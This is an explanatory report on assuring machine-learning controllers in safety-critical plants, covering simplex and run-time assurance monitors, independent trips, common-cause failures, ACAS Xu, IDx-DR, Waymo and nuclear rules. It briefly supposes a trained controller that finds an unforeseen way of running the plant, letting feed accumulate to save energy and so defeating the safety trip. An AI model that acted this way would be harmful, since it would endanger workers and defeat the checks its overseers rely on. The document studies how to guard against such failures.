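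Alarms should not depend on the model or its sensors, because a single fault could then both cause the overheating and hide it. Bainbridge reported a suggestion to show the main readings on directly wired displays and leave the detail to software. In the plant, an alarm on the valve position would reveal a weakening pump while the temperature still looked normal. With the temperature rising 2 °C a minute, an alarm at 84 °C sounds after two minutes. If the operator takes a minute to notice it and eight more to diagnose the fault and act, the response comes at 11 minutes, one minute too late. Automatic monitors that act without an operator are part of the design of autonomous control.

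Letting the operator act before diagnosing the fault saves more time. With a switch that returns the valve to the ordinary controller, the operator doesn't need to know what the model did wrong. Without the five minutes of diagnosis, the operator needs seven minutes, which is fast enough even if the vessel heats up by 2 °C a minute. This works when the model is at fault, but not when the pump has stopped, because the ordinary controller can't cool the vessel without it. The company must also accept that operators will sometimes use the switch unnecessarily. If it reprimands them for lost production, they will go back to diagnosing first.

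Some processes have no such fallback. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response wherever a failure develops within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. An aircraft needs continuous control, so someone or something has to stabilise it, and skill in manual control matters more.

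To preserve that skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impossible. Practice on the running plant adds some risk. Twenty minutes in each of three daily shifts is about 4 per cent of the time, so if operators lose control ten times as often per hour as the automatic loop does, demands on the trip rise by more than a third. The plant could restrict hands-on practice to steady conditions and use a simulator for faults.

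Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, likewise wants pilots and air traffic controllers to learn the logic and pitfalls of their automated systems. However, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, which can also increase the problem they are meant to reduce. For example, a long manual of takeover procedures might teach operators to search for the right page when they should be watching the plant.

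### Whether supervision only shifts the blame

A more cynical view is that companies keep a person in the loop mainly to have somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

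Criticism of human supervision is justified where a company relies on it without giving people the means to do it. Supervision can still be useful, because people do recover from failures and designers cannot foresee every situation. Someone with the authority to stop a process can also act on information the model does not have, such as a phone call from a maintenance team. How useful supervision is at a particular plant depends on how often its operators succeed.

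Measuring how often operators step in in time also affects who should be responsible when they don't. A company that claims its operators stop nine incidents in ten has accepted that they will miss the tenth, so it is responsible for the consequences of an ordinary miss. Watching television on duty is not an ordinary miss, but a company that knows people become complacent is also responsible for checking whether they have. If the company cannot show that its operators would notice a problem, understand it and act in time, it should grade the model as autonomous and leave the operator out of the risk calculation, though it can still keep someone at the screen.

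## Autonomous control behind an independent safety system

If the company leaves the operator out of its risk calculation, equipment has to catch the model's mistakes. The main way to do this is to let the trained model run the process while a simple conventional system keeps the plant safe. Engineers can analyse the simple system with existing methods. For the model, they need only an upper limit on how often it fails, which is easier to establish than a reason to trust each of its decisions.

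### How much the trip can absorb

Suppose the chemical company replaces its trip with a better one, which fails once in 1,000 demands. The cooling loop still loses control once in ten years, so the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year. That is one-fifth of the company's target of 0.0005.

The multiplication assumes that the two failures are unrelated. If a share *s* of the controller's failures also disables the trip, the accident rate is:

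demands a year × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × the trip's probability of failure on demand)

| Controller | Demands a year | Share that also disables the trip | Accidents a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 0.1 | None | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Model that fails more often | 1 | None | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Model as reliable as the ordinary controller, with a shared fault | 0.1 | 5 per cent | 0.0051 | About 200 years |

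A model that causes one demand a year makes accidents ten times as frequent, which is twice the target rate. The company could meet the target with a trip that fails once in 2,000 demands. The shared fault makes accidents about fifty times as frequent, and a better trip cannot fix this, because the shared fault would still cause 0.005 accidents a year even if the trip never failed for any other reason.

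To meet the target with 0.1 demands a year, no more than about one controller failure in 250 may disable the trip. Operating experience can't confirm this figure. By the rule of three, the company would have to see 750 controller failures (three divided by 1/250) that all left the trip working, which would take 7,500 years at one failure a decade. The evidence has to come from the design, by showing that the two systems have no part, signal or condition in common.

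### The limit on claims for an ordinary control system

The calculation also gives a developer an incentive to be optimistic about its model's reliability. If the developer could claim that the model loses control only once in 1,000 years, a trip that failed half the time would meet the target.

IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, does not allow claims of this kind. Under clause 8.2.2, when a basic process control system could start an accident sequence, an assessor may not assume that its dangerous failures average fewer than 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is 0.088 a year or one in about 11 years. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, calls this a hard floor and probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. The plant's assumption of one failure in ten years is therefore close to the lowest rate the standard accepts.

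The clause limits what an assessor may assume, and a control system may well perform better. A system that performs worse can't use the figure, so a model that loses control once a month has to go into the calculation at 12 a year. A company that wants to claim less than 10⁻⁵ has to treat the loop as a safety function, and Kenexis notes that this turns over-optimistic loops into SIL 1 controllers. For a trained model, that would bring back the safety requirements that the independent trip was meant to make unnecessary.

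Another clause limits the credit for an ordinary control system that acts as a protection. According to Kenexis, a consultancy, the clause caps the credit at a tenfold reduction in risk, allows at most two items per accident scenario, and requires a check for common causes. If the model causes the problem and a guard in the same control system catches it, the allowance is probably used up. Kenexis also warns that a control computer with a second one on hot standby is not redundant. If both computers run the same model, the standby will repeat the model's mistakes.

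### A complex controller, a simple one and a switch

The trip protects the vessel, but the plant loses production each time it acts. A guard that acts earlier and more gently can prevent most of those shutdowns. Engineers call the usual arrangement the simplex architecture. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, Seto and others proposed it under that name in 1998, and Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for trying out new controllers on critical systems, and updating them while the system runs, without endangering the system.

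The design has three parts. In the plant, the trained model is the complex controller, which performs better but comes with no guarantee. The ordinary controller is the simple one. A monitor decides which of them works the coolant valve. Every second, the arrangement goes through the same steps:

1. The monitor reads the vessel temperature.
2. The model and the ordinary controller each calculate a valve position.
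3. The monitor checks whether the ordinary controller could still bring the vessel back if the model kept control for one more second.
4. If it could, the valve follows the model. Otherwise it follows the ordinary controller.

The third step is to check whether the plant can still recover, however poor the model's decision is. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the complex controller could as easily be a human pilot, and that this approach requires extensive verification of the backup and the decision logic.

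If the guard is part of the control system and is given the full tenfold credit, a model that loses control once a year causes 0.1 demands on the trip per year, and the accident rate returns to 0.0001 a year. The guard does not help with a failed coolant pump, which the trip must still handle.

### Switching early enough

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out that the hardest part of the design is determining which states the backup can recover from. In the plant, a temperature separates those states from the unrecoverable ones.

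The worst the model can do is close the valve completely. Suppose the vessel then warms by 4 °C a minute at 85 °C, and the rate doubles with every further 10 °C. After a switch, the valve takes half a minute to open, and the cooling takes two more minutes to stop the rise. The engineers want the temperature to peak below 95 °C so that the trip doesn't act.

The monitor has to switch at about 82 °C. It could switch at 85 °C if the vessel warmed at a constant 4 °C a minute, gaining 10 °C in those two and a half minutes, but the reaction speeds up as it warms. The highest permitted target is 84 °C, which is above the switching point, so the guard would interrupt normal running.

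A minimum valve opening solves this. If it halves the worst rate of warming, the monitor doesn't need to act until about 87 °C, which leaves 3 °C between the highest target and the guard.

A monitor that used the rate of warming as well as the temperature could tolerate a warm but steady vessel, but it would be more sensitive to noise. If the thermometer's reading jumps by 0.1 °C from one second to the next, the monitor will calculate a rise of 6 °C a minute. Averaging the readings over half a minute removes most of the error but delays the switch, and every second of delay lowers the temperature at which the monitor has to act.

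Engineers can also replace the fixed line with a calculation. The original design needs proof in advance that the backup works. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. Before each valve movement in the plant, a computer would predict what would happen if the model's command took effect and the backup then took over. It would allow the command only if the predicted temperature stayed below 95 °C. In the paper's case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. However, if the simulation of the reactor underestimates how fast a contaminated feed heats up, the check will pass commands that it should block.

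The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the model. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design. They propose switching back and retraining the model on the situation that caused the trouble. Switching back makes sense in the plant, where one brief disturbance shouldn't permanently remove the model from control. Retraining the model while it is in service, however, would restart the count of failure-free operation.

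### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation has turned the same idea into a standard. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, describes run-time assurance, which means keeping a system safe by watching and limiting it while it works. ASTM lists this edition as the active one. The standard was written with unmanned aircraft in mind and covers any "complex function" that developers did not build to aviation's usual practices, whether because it uses machine learning or because it came from a car-parts supplier that won't release the source code.

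Four assured components surround the complex function. Their counterparts in the plant would be:

| Component | Job | In the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other components use it | Compares the vessel thermometer with the coolant's outlet temperature |
| Safety monitor | Chooses which source is in control | Selects the ordinary controller at 87 °C |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one source at a time | Connects the valve to the model or to the ordinary controller |
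| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | The ordinary controller |

The input manager is a useful addition to the simplex design. A thermometer stuck at 80 °C passes a range check, but a consistency check can catch the fault by comparing physically related readings. If the coolant leaving the vessel keeps getting hotter while the vessel reading stays at 80 °C, one of the instruments is wrong.

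The standard distinguishes two limits. The outer limit, the predefined bounds, is 95 °C in the plant, and the guard must never let the temperature exceed it. The inner limit, 87 °C, is the threshold at which the monitor acts. Above 87 °C, the recovery function may bring the temperature back down and return control to the model, or it may keep control and hold the temperature between the two limits. If the temperature passes 95 °C, the guard has failed, even if the trip then protects the vessel.

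The designer also has to calculate the guard's coverage, the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble and some recovery function can deal with it. Suppose the plant's monitor works at every production rate, but the engineers tuned the ordinary controller only for rates above half of capacity. The model may then run only above half of capacity, even if it performs well at lower rates. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, say that designers have to close such gaps with new monitors and recovery functions or forbid operation there.

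With run-time assurance, the guard's components need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed without them, even if that is level A. This still saves work, because that level applies to a few short programs instead of a neural network, and the network can be updated later with little change to the approval. EASA is more cautious, because its exclusions at the most critical levels may apply even where a conventional backup exists.

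In one of ASTM's examples, the unassured function is a person. An automatic system on US Air Force F-16s leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. Even licensed pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system only has to judge whether a recovery is still possible, not whether the pilot is flying well.

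### What monitors can recognise

Adelard's 2026 report for the UK nuclear regulator covers other kinds of AI as well as controllers. It offers three ways to justify an AI component that will sometimes fail. The owner can show that the rest of the system tolerates any output from the component, that other components prevent the hazards its failures would cause, or that the AI prevents worse risks than it creates.

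When a model changes the temperature target between 76 and 84 °C, no monitor has to decide whether a target is right, because the plant is safe at every temperature in that range. Adelard adds that the plant would be just as safe if a random number generator chose the targets. The plant's operator therefore still has to show that the model does something useful that a conventional controller would not, such as saving energy or reducing spoiled batches.

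A model that works the valve directly needs the second justification, and Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor for it.

**Environment monitors** check that the model's inputs lie within the conditions it was built for. In the plant, this could mean stopping the model if the feed rate leaves the range in the training records. Such checks are much harder for images, or for unusual combinations of ordinary readings. A feed rate of 90 per cent and a coolant flow of 40 per cent may each be common in the records but never occur together. Detectors for such unfamiliar inputs also depend on the training data, so they can share its gaps, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on them.

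**Health monitors** look for signs of uncertainty inside the model, such as a low confidence score. They usually depend on the model's own calculations, so errors in them can mislead the monitors too.

**Behaviour monitors** check outputs against fixed limits. Adelard's examples include a limit on valve positions in a cooling system. These monitors are the easiest to analyse, but tighter limits remove more of the benefit of using a model.

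The company wants the model to work in a region that is both safe (no hazard follows) and effective (the model performs well). Engineers can usually map the safe region from the physics of the plant. They find the effective region through tests, and it may contain small pockets where the model goes wrong for no visible reason. This is a good reason to monitor the vessel rather than the model's commands. A temperature monitor on the vessel catches a plausible but wrong valve command as soon as it affects the temperature, without anyone having to recognise the command as wrong.

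An independent safety system can only catch effects that it measures. If a wrong command slowly corrodes the cooling pipes, the temperature stays normal for months, so a system that monitors only temperature will not detect the damage. Engineers therefore need to choose a separate quantity to measure for each hazard, which they cannot do for hazards they have not thought of.

Adelard also doubts that many AI systems will have a conventional backup, since owners usually turn to AI for tasks that conventional programs can't do. Without a backup, the monitor has to hand over to a person, which causes delays. The chemical plant is a favourable case because an ordinary controller already works adequately.

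### Checking a network against its table

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks illustrate a different kind of guard. The table of advice they replaced took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the aircraft's computers, while the 45 networks fit in less than 3 megabytes. Developers tested a network version in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but according to *Reluplex*, this is not enough to prove that the networks have no faults.

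*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) later reported that, in states that require an avoidance manoeuvre, the networks agree with the table only about 57 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the network. An average over all states can hide this. As an invented example, if 92 per cent of states need no manoeuvre and a network agrees with the table in 98 per cent of those, it could agree in only 60 per cent of the others and still score about 95 per cent overall.

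Advice that differs from the table's doesn't always lead to a collision, because the system issues new advice every second and a later correction may be enough. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore examined whole flights. They started with every arrangement in which two aircraft at the same height are within 500 feet of each other, and worked backwards one second at a time to find the earlier positions from which the networks' advice could have led there. If a chain reached back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system starts to act, the networks' advice had turned a normal encounter into a near collision.

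"Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe" assumes perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even under these conditions, it finds collisions with the original networks. The collision-avoidance system was an early prototype, but the result shows why checking single outputs isn't enough. In a plant, each small valve movement in a sequence could look reasonable, yet together they could overheat a vessel.

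Engineers correct the network's errors with a "safety net". They compare the network with the table in advance and store the correct entry wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there, so its output agrees with the table at every point the engineers checked. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes an earlier study in which a network of about 122 megabytes agreed with the table 95.4 per cent of the time and needed only 162 kilobytes of corrections.

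The 2026 work tested many network designs on simplified, openly available versions of the system. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units reproduced at least 97 per cent of the data. With the corrections included, the horizontal system shrank by a factor of almost 1,000 and the vertical one by more than ten. A less accurate network needs a longer list of corrections, but it doesn't make the combination unsafe.

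The 2026 study checked agreement only at points on a grid, but real aircraft also fly between those points. The earlier study divided the space into boxes and verified each one. This method covers the points in between, but the study applied it to only a small part of the system. Neither check would reveal a mistake in the table itself.

Above all, the method needs a table of right answers. Nobody has one for the chemical reactor, so its engineers can't correct the model's errors in advance and have to limit the consequences instead.

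### Faults that reach both systems

The 5 per cent in the earlier calculation could come from ordinary equipment that the model and the trip share, such as a thermometer, a power supply or a network connection. Even separate thermometers will share an error if a technician calibrates both against the same faulty reference.

A controller can also defeat a trip without sharing any part with it. The trip works by cutting off the feed, which is enough only if little unreacted feed remains in the vessel. Suppose the model keeps the vessel too cool for several hours to save energy later, and feed builds up. When the temperature rises again, the trip acts at 100 °C, but the feed already inside keeps reacting and bursts the vessel. An inspection of the wiring would not reveal this hazard, because the two systems are wired completely independently.

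A trained model makes this more likely than an ordinary controller does, because it may find ways of running the plant that nobody had tried when engineers designed the trip. The analysis of the trip rests on assumptions about the state of the plant when a demand comes, and each needs its own guard. Here that could be a lower limit on temperature, or a separate calculation that stops the feed when too much has accumulated.

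### A guard that acts too often

A guard can also fail because people adjust it. The plant's monitor makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one check in a million wrongly finds a problem, the ordinary controller takes over unnecessarily about 32 times a year. If the model has one real failure a year, about 32 of every 33 takeovers are false alarms. Operators who see production dip each time will conclude that the guard is at fault.

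Suppose a shift manager raises the threshold from 87 to 92 °C, and the false takeovers stop. When the model next fails, the vessel passes 100 °C before the ordinary controller can stop the rise, and the trip has to act. Demands on the trip return to one a year, up from 0.1, and accidents return to 0.001 a year, up from 0.0001. The test records for the trip and the model don't change, so the company would see no sign of the tenfold rise in risk until the extra shutdowns began.

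The one-second braking delay in Uber's test car came from the same pressure, although engineers rather than operators added it. Adelard warns that frequent false alarms also undermine confidence in the equipment. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate of false activation in advance and prevent rapid switching back and forth. For example, the monitor could return the valve to the model only after the vessel has stayed below 84 °C for 20 minutes.

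It helps if the ordinary controller starts from the valve's current position when it takes over, because operators have little reason to interfere if production hardly changes. The company should also require an engineer's approval for any change to the threshold, and count the takeovers. A rising count may show that the model is drifting before the trip is needed.

### Reactors and process plants

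Cetiner and Ramuhalli planned along the same lines for their small experimental reactor at Oak Ridge. They proposed using approved components wherever a function affected safety, including in the reactor's protection system. They would allow more advanced methods only in controls with no safety role, and only if those methods had a sufficient industrial record. They set these limits partly to avoid trouble with the regulator on a tight schedule. Because of the industrial record requirement, they chose a conventional program with fixed states for start-up and shutdown, so their design provides little evidence of how a learned controller would perform.

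In March 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, and the chemical company JSR announced that a controller based on reinforcement learning had run a distillation process at a JSR plant for 35 days. The trial showed that such a controller can work on real equipment, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Even if the controller never lost control, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less often than once in about 12 days, or 31 times a year. If it did fail 31 times a year, and the safety trip behind it failed once in 1,000 demands, there would be an accident about every 32 years.

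Three years without a loss of control would support a claim that losses occur no more than once a year. The chemical company could then meet its safety target with a trip that fails once in 2,000 demands, and the guard on the valve would provide a further margin. It could accumulate the three years of operation sooner by running the model at several similar plants, each with its own trip. Until then, it could keep the ordinary controller on the valve and let the model change only the controller's setpoint.

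## Machine learning with no independent protection behind it

The highest grade covers two situations. In one, the model itself performs the safety function, for example by deciding alone when to cut off the chemical reactor's feed. In the other, separate equipment exists but cannot correct the model's mistake in time. For example, a driverless car's backup computer can stop the car, but may act too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian the main software failed to recognise.

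Supporters and opponents of such uses can agree on the limits of testing. They disagree mainly about what to compare the model with.

### The case for exclusion

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission start from the rule that technology should be as simple as the job allows. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of their control panels and readily notice when one misbehaves, but they can't do this with a neural network.

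A model may also fail, and its failure may spread through the plant, in ways nobody expected. That is tolerable if another component limits the model's output. Without one, the owner has to know the possible failures beforehand, but the three regulators do not think it is currently feasible to trace how most AI systems get from input to output.

The third premise is severity. Nuclear plants have several independent layers of defence so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust. This principle counts against relying on any single device, whether or not it contains a model. But an owner who had to rely on a single device could at least analyse it if it contained no model.

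The three regulators do not ban this use of machine learning, and their paper sets no requirements. They expect that researchers may in time develop ways to verify AI where failure would be severe, and they want those methods clearly demonstrated before anyone relies on them. The older entry against AI in IEC 61508-3 does not settle whether this use is acceptable either, because it concerns fault correction.

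The argument against using a model here is strongest where a simple alternative exists. If no conventional device can do the job, the simplicity rule no longer excludes the model, and the argument depends on the model's unknown failures and the severity of their consequences.

### Guidance on operational technology

On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and partner agencies in five other countries issued advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as the plant's cooling loop. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". LLMs are large language models, and "safety" here means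 physical safety.

The agencies give two reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can invent plausible but false information, which would mislead operators. The second reason applies even if an operator makes the final decision.

The sentence has limited reach. It appears in one row of a table of risks, the advice is voluntary, and the words "such as" leave its scope unclear. Elsewhere, the agencies' list of established and potential uses includes small, pre-trained predictive models that run on local controllers for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. The advice therefore clearly covers a chatbot that decides whether to shut the reactor down, but may not cover a small forecasting model in the chemical plant.

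For other kinds of AI, the agencies advise owners to limit active control without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They also want a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. A trip can't meet the first recommendation because it has to act within seconds. The second effectively requires the protection missing at this grade.

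For security reasons, CISA and its partners also recommend in their guidance designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. A model that only advises can work this way, but a model that trips the reactor needs some connection back to the plant, which an attacker might use. Some suppliers' AI features also need an internet connection, which would make them a poor choice for a safety function.

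### The case for permission

For some jobs, machine learning has no conventional software alternative. Nobody has written a set of rules that reliably recognises a pedestrian in a video image or early disease in a photograph of an eye. The choice is then between a trained model, a person and leaving the job undone.

People may also do the job worse than a model. They get tired, drunk and distracted, and they can be scarce. An owner who rejects a model that fails one time in 100 and keeps a person who fails one time in 50 will have twice as many failures as with the model.

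Delay can also cause deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Under most of the conditions they modelled, the earlier start saved more lives, and over decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. The result depends on the cars actually being 10 per cent safer on the first day, which is hard to establish, and on their improving with experience.

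Each of these arguments needs a measured comparison. Human error does not justify using a model until someone has counted the mistakes that people and the model make under the same conditions. The comparison also has to include every reasonable alternative, because a model that performs better than a tired operator may still perform worse than a thermometer and a relay.

### As low as reasonably practicable

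To weigh such alternatives, UK safety law requires an operator to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of that phrase comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The employer has to take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Regulators also treat some risks as intolerable, however much it would take to reduce them.

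Suppose the chemical company could add a second ordinary trip that cuts bursts from 0.0005 a year to almost zero, preventing about 0.01 bursts over 20 years. If the company values the deaths and damage from a burst at £40 million, the trip is worth about £400,000. A trip costing £600,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to install it, because £600,000 is not grossly out of proportion to £400,000. If the trip cost £10 million, the company could reasonably refuse.

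The last category in Adelard's route map covers "constrained" safety-critical AI components, whose failure would significantly affect safety functions. An owner could justify one by showing that it removes more risk than it adds and that the risk from its use is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The constraints might include a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision, or a preference for understandable models over better-performing ones.

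Adelard recognises that the constraints could become so strict that the model loses its advantage over conventional equipment, and that the rest of the system would have to tolerate some wrong behaviour. It thinks using AI may not be feasible at all in some safety-critical applications. In its route map, it expects the first low-integrity systems within one to five years and critical ones within three to ten, though the pace depends on demand and research. In March 2026 it judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase, identifying gaps.

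The calculation should also include doubt about the model. Suppose assessors are 90 per cent sure that a model fails one demand in 1,000, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that a gap in its training data makes it fail half of them. Its expected probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.05. The second term is more than 50 times the first, so an owner who enters only 0.001 leaves out nearly all the risk.

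### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and the patient may notice nothing until sight is at risk. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient has more than mild disease. No doctor needs to interpret the images or the result.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the pivotal trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites in the United States. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a short training course. A specialist reading centre independently assessed the same patients, using wider-field photographs and retinal scans.

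The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After adjusting for how they recruited patients, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, against goals of 85 and 82.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82 to 91 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the goal.

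The system misses about one case in eight. A protective function with that failure rate would not qualify even for SIL 1. The permission is still reasonable, because the disease usually develops over years and a negative result comes with an instruction to return in 12 months. The second test is not fully independent, since the same model may miss the same faint signs again, but the signs may be clearer by then.

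The alternative to an autonomous AI examination is often no examination. In a trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, young people with diabetes either had an autonomous AI examination at their clinic or received a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months everyone in the first group had been examined, against 22 per cent of the second. At those rates, if 100 patients had the disease, a specialist who never missed a case would find 22, while a system with the earlier trial's sensitivity would find about 87. This is a rough estimate because it combines trials of adults and young people. It also leaves out the option of having trained people grade photographs, as England's screening programme has long done, which gets more patients examined without giving a model the final decision.

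The FDA originally authorised the system only for adults of 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and only with one model of camera. It excluded patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly. The system does not check for other eye diseases such as glaucoma.

It also has final authority only over negative results, because a positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who will catch a false alarm before any treatment. The trial's most important number is therefore the share of sick patients the system clears.

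### Driverless cars

Waymo carries passengers in several American cities with nobody behind the wheel. Its cars have a backup computer and duplicate brakes and steering. Remote staff can send a car guidance when it requests help, but they can't take over in time to prevent a collision. Protection against a wrong driving decision therefore comes mostly from the driving system itself.

Waymo's own researchers have made the main comparison with human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues reported that, over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90 per cent over 127 million miles to September 2025. The fleet has driven a great deal since then, so more evidence is now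 available than these figures cover.

The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes in the same areas, limited to similar vehicles and roads and weighted towards the places where Waymo drives. It averages over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive driver in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed part of this problem by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had about 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury than drivers of recent models. Waymo took part in both comparisons, although outsiders can check many of the crashes because US rules require companies to report them.

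The evidence on injuries is strong. Modest errors in the baseline could not explain an 80 to 90 per cent reduction, and the reduction appears in both crash reports and insurance claims.

Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at which human drivers would cause between one and two deaths in 127 million miles. Waymo cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes by then. In San Francisco a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and in Tempe a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo before another car struck him.

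With two deaths counted, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fleet's death rate is about five per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated no longer applies, because it assumes no deaths. The fleet would now have to reach about 580 million miles without a third death to show that its rate is no higher than the human rate. This count is harsh on Waymo because it attributes both deaths entirely to a car that somebody else hit. If researchers counted only deaths that the software caused, they would have to judge human drivers by the same rule, and police reports do not always make that possible.

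A car that has far fewer serious crashes will probably cause fewer deaths, unless its software has a rare fault that kills without first causing many injuries. Crash totals also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to end in a crash. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

A regulator can also withdraw the permission. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a safe state, but the software had misjudged the collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks.

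### Reactors that don't rely on operators

The main US licensing rules for existing reactors require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. On 25 March 2026, the US regulator announced an alternative called Part 53 (NRC, 2026). It took effect on 29 April (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026).

Part 53 creates a class of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants. The online federal code (eCFR) sets out the criteria in *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. The plant must meet its safety limits without relying on human action, and human error must not be able to disable its safety features. Designers can achieve this through inherent characteristics, such as a core whose reaction slows as it heats up, or through engineered protection.

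These plants still have operators. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, employees in the relevant jobs receive a general licence to work the controls. These employees replace individually licensed operators, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. According to eCFR, they must be able to receive reactor data, dispatch maintenance staff and start a shutdown immediately "from their location".

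That wording could allow for a remote operator. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a secondary summary, goes further and lists remote operation among the approaches contemplated in the final rule. None of the provisions above expressly permits an empty site, and the rule requires someone to be present while staff alter the core, such as during refuelling. The safest reading is that Part 53 removes the need for operators in the safety calculation and makes remote operation conceivable, but each plant's staffing depends on its licence.

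The eCFR's provisions on load following (changing a reactor's output to match demand) allow a plant to rely on cautious automatic protection, an automated control system or an operator. The control system could be an ordinary program. The rule doesn't mention trained models, but it doesn't exclude them either.

A gap analysis for the NRC reached a similar result for the older rules. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Southwest Research Institute found 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps, often because they implied that a person would do a task. Most of the regulations themselves only require that someone or something completes the action. An applicant could therefore propose a trained model as a safety function, but would have to show by risk assessment that the plant meets its limits. That assessment needs a failure probability for the model, which the three regulators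 consider nobody can supply.

The framework may change again. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 1 July 2026 proposal to amend Part 53 and other rules. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version to review around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### A model as the plant's only trip

The reasons for permitting autonomous eye diagnosis and driverless cars don't apply to the chemical plant's trip. A patient may have no other eye examination that year, and eye disease usually allows time for another test. Waymo learns something from every mile its fleet drives. The plant can have a thermometer and a relay, its trip is needed only once in ten years, and an overheating reactor doesn't allow time for another test.

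The ALARP test leads to the same conclusion. An ordinary trip is cheap, engineers can analyse it, and it already meets the company's target. Replacing it with a model would only add risk, so the company should keep the ordinary trip.

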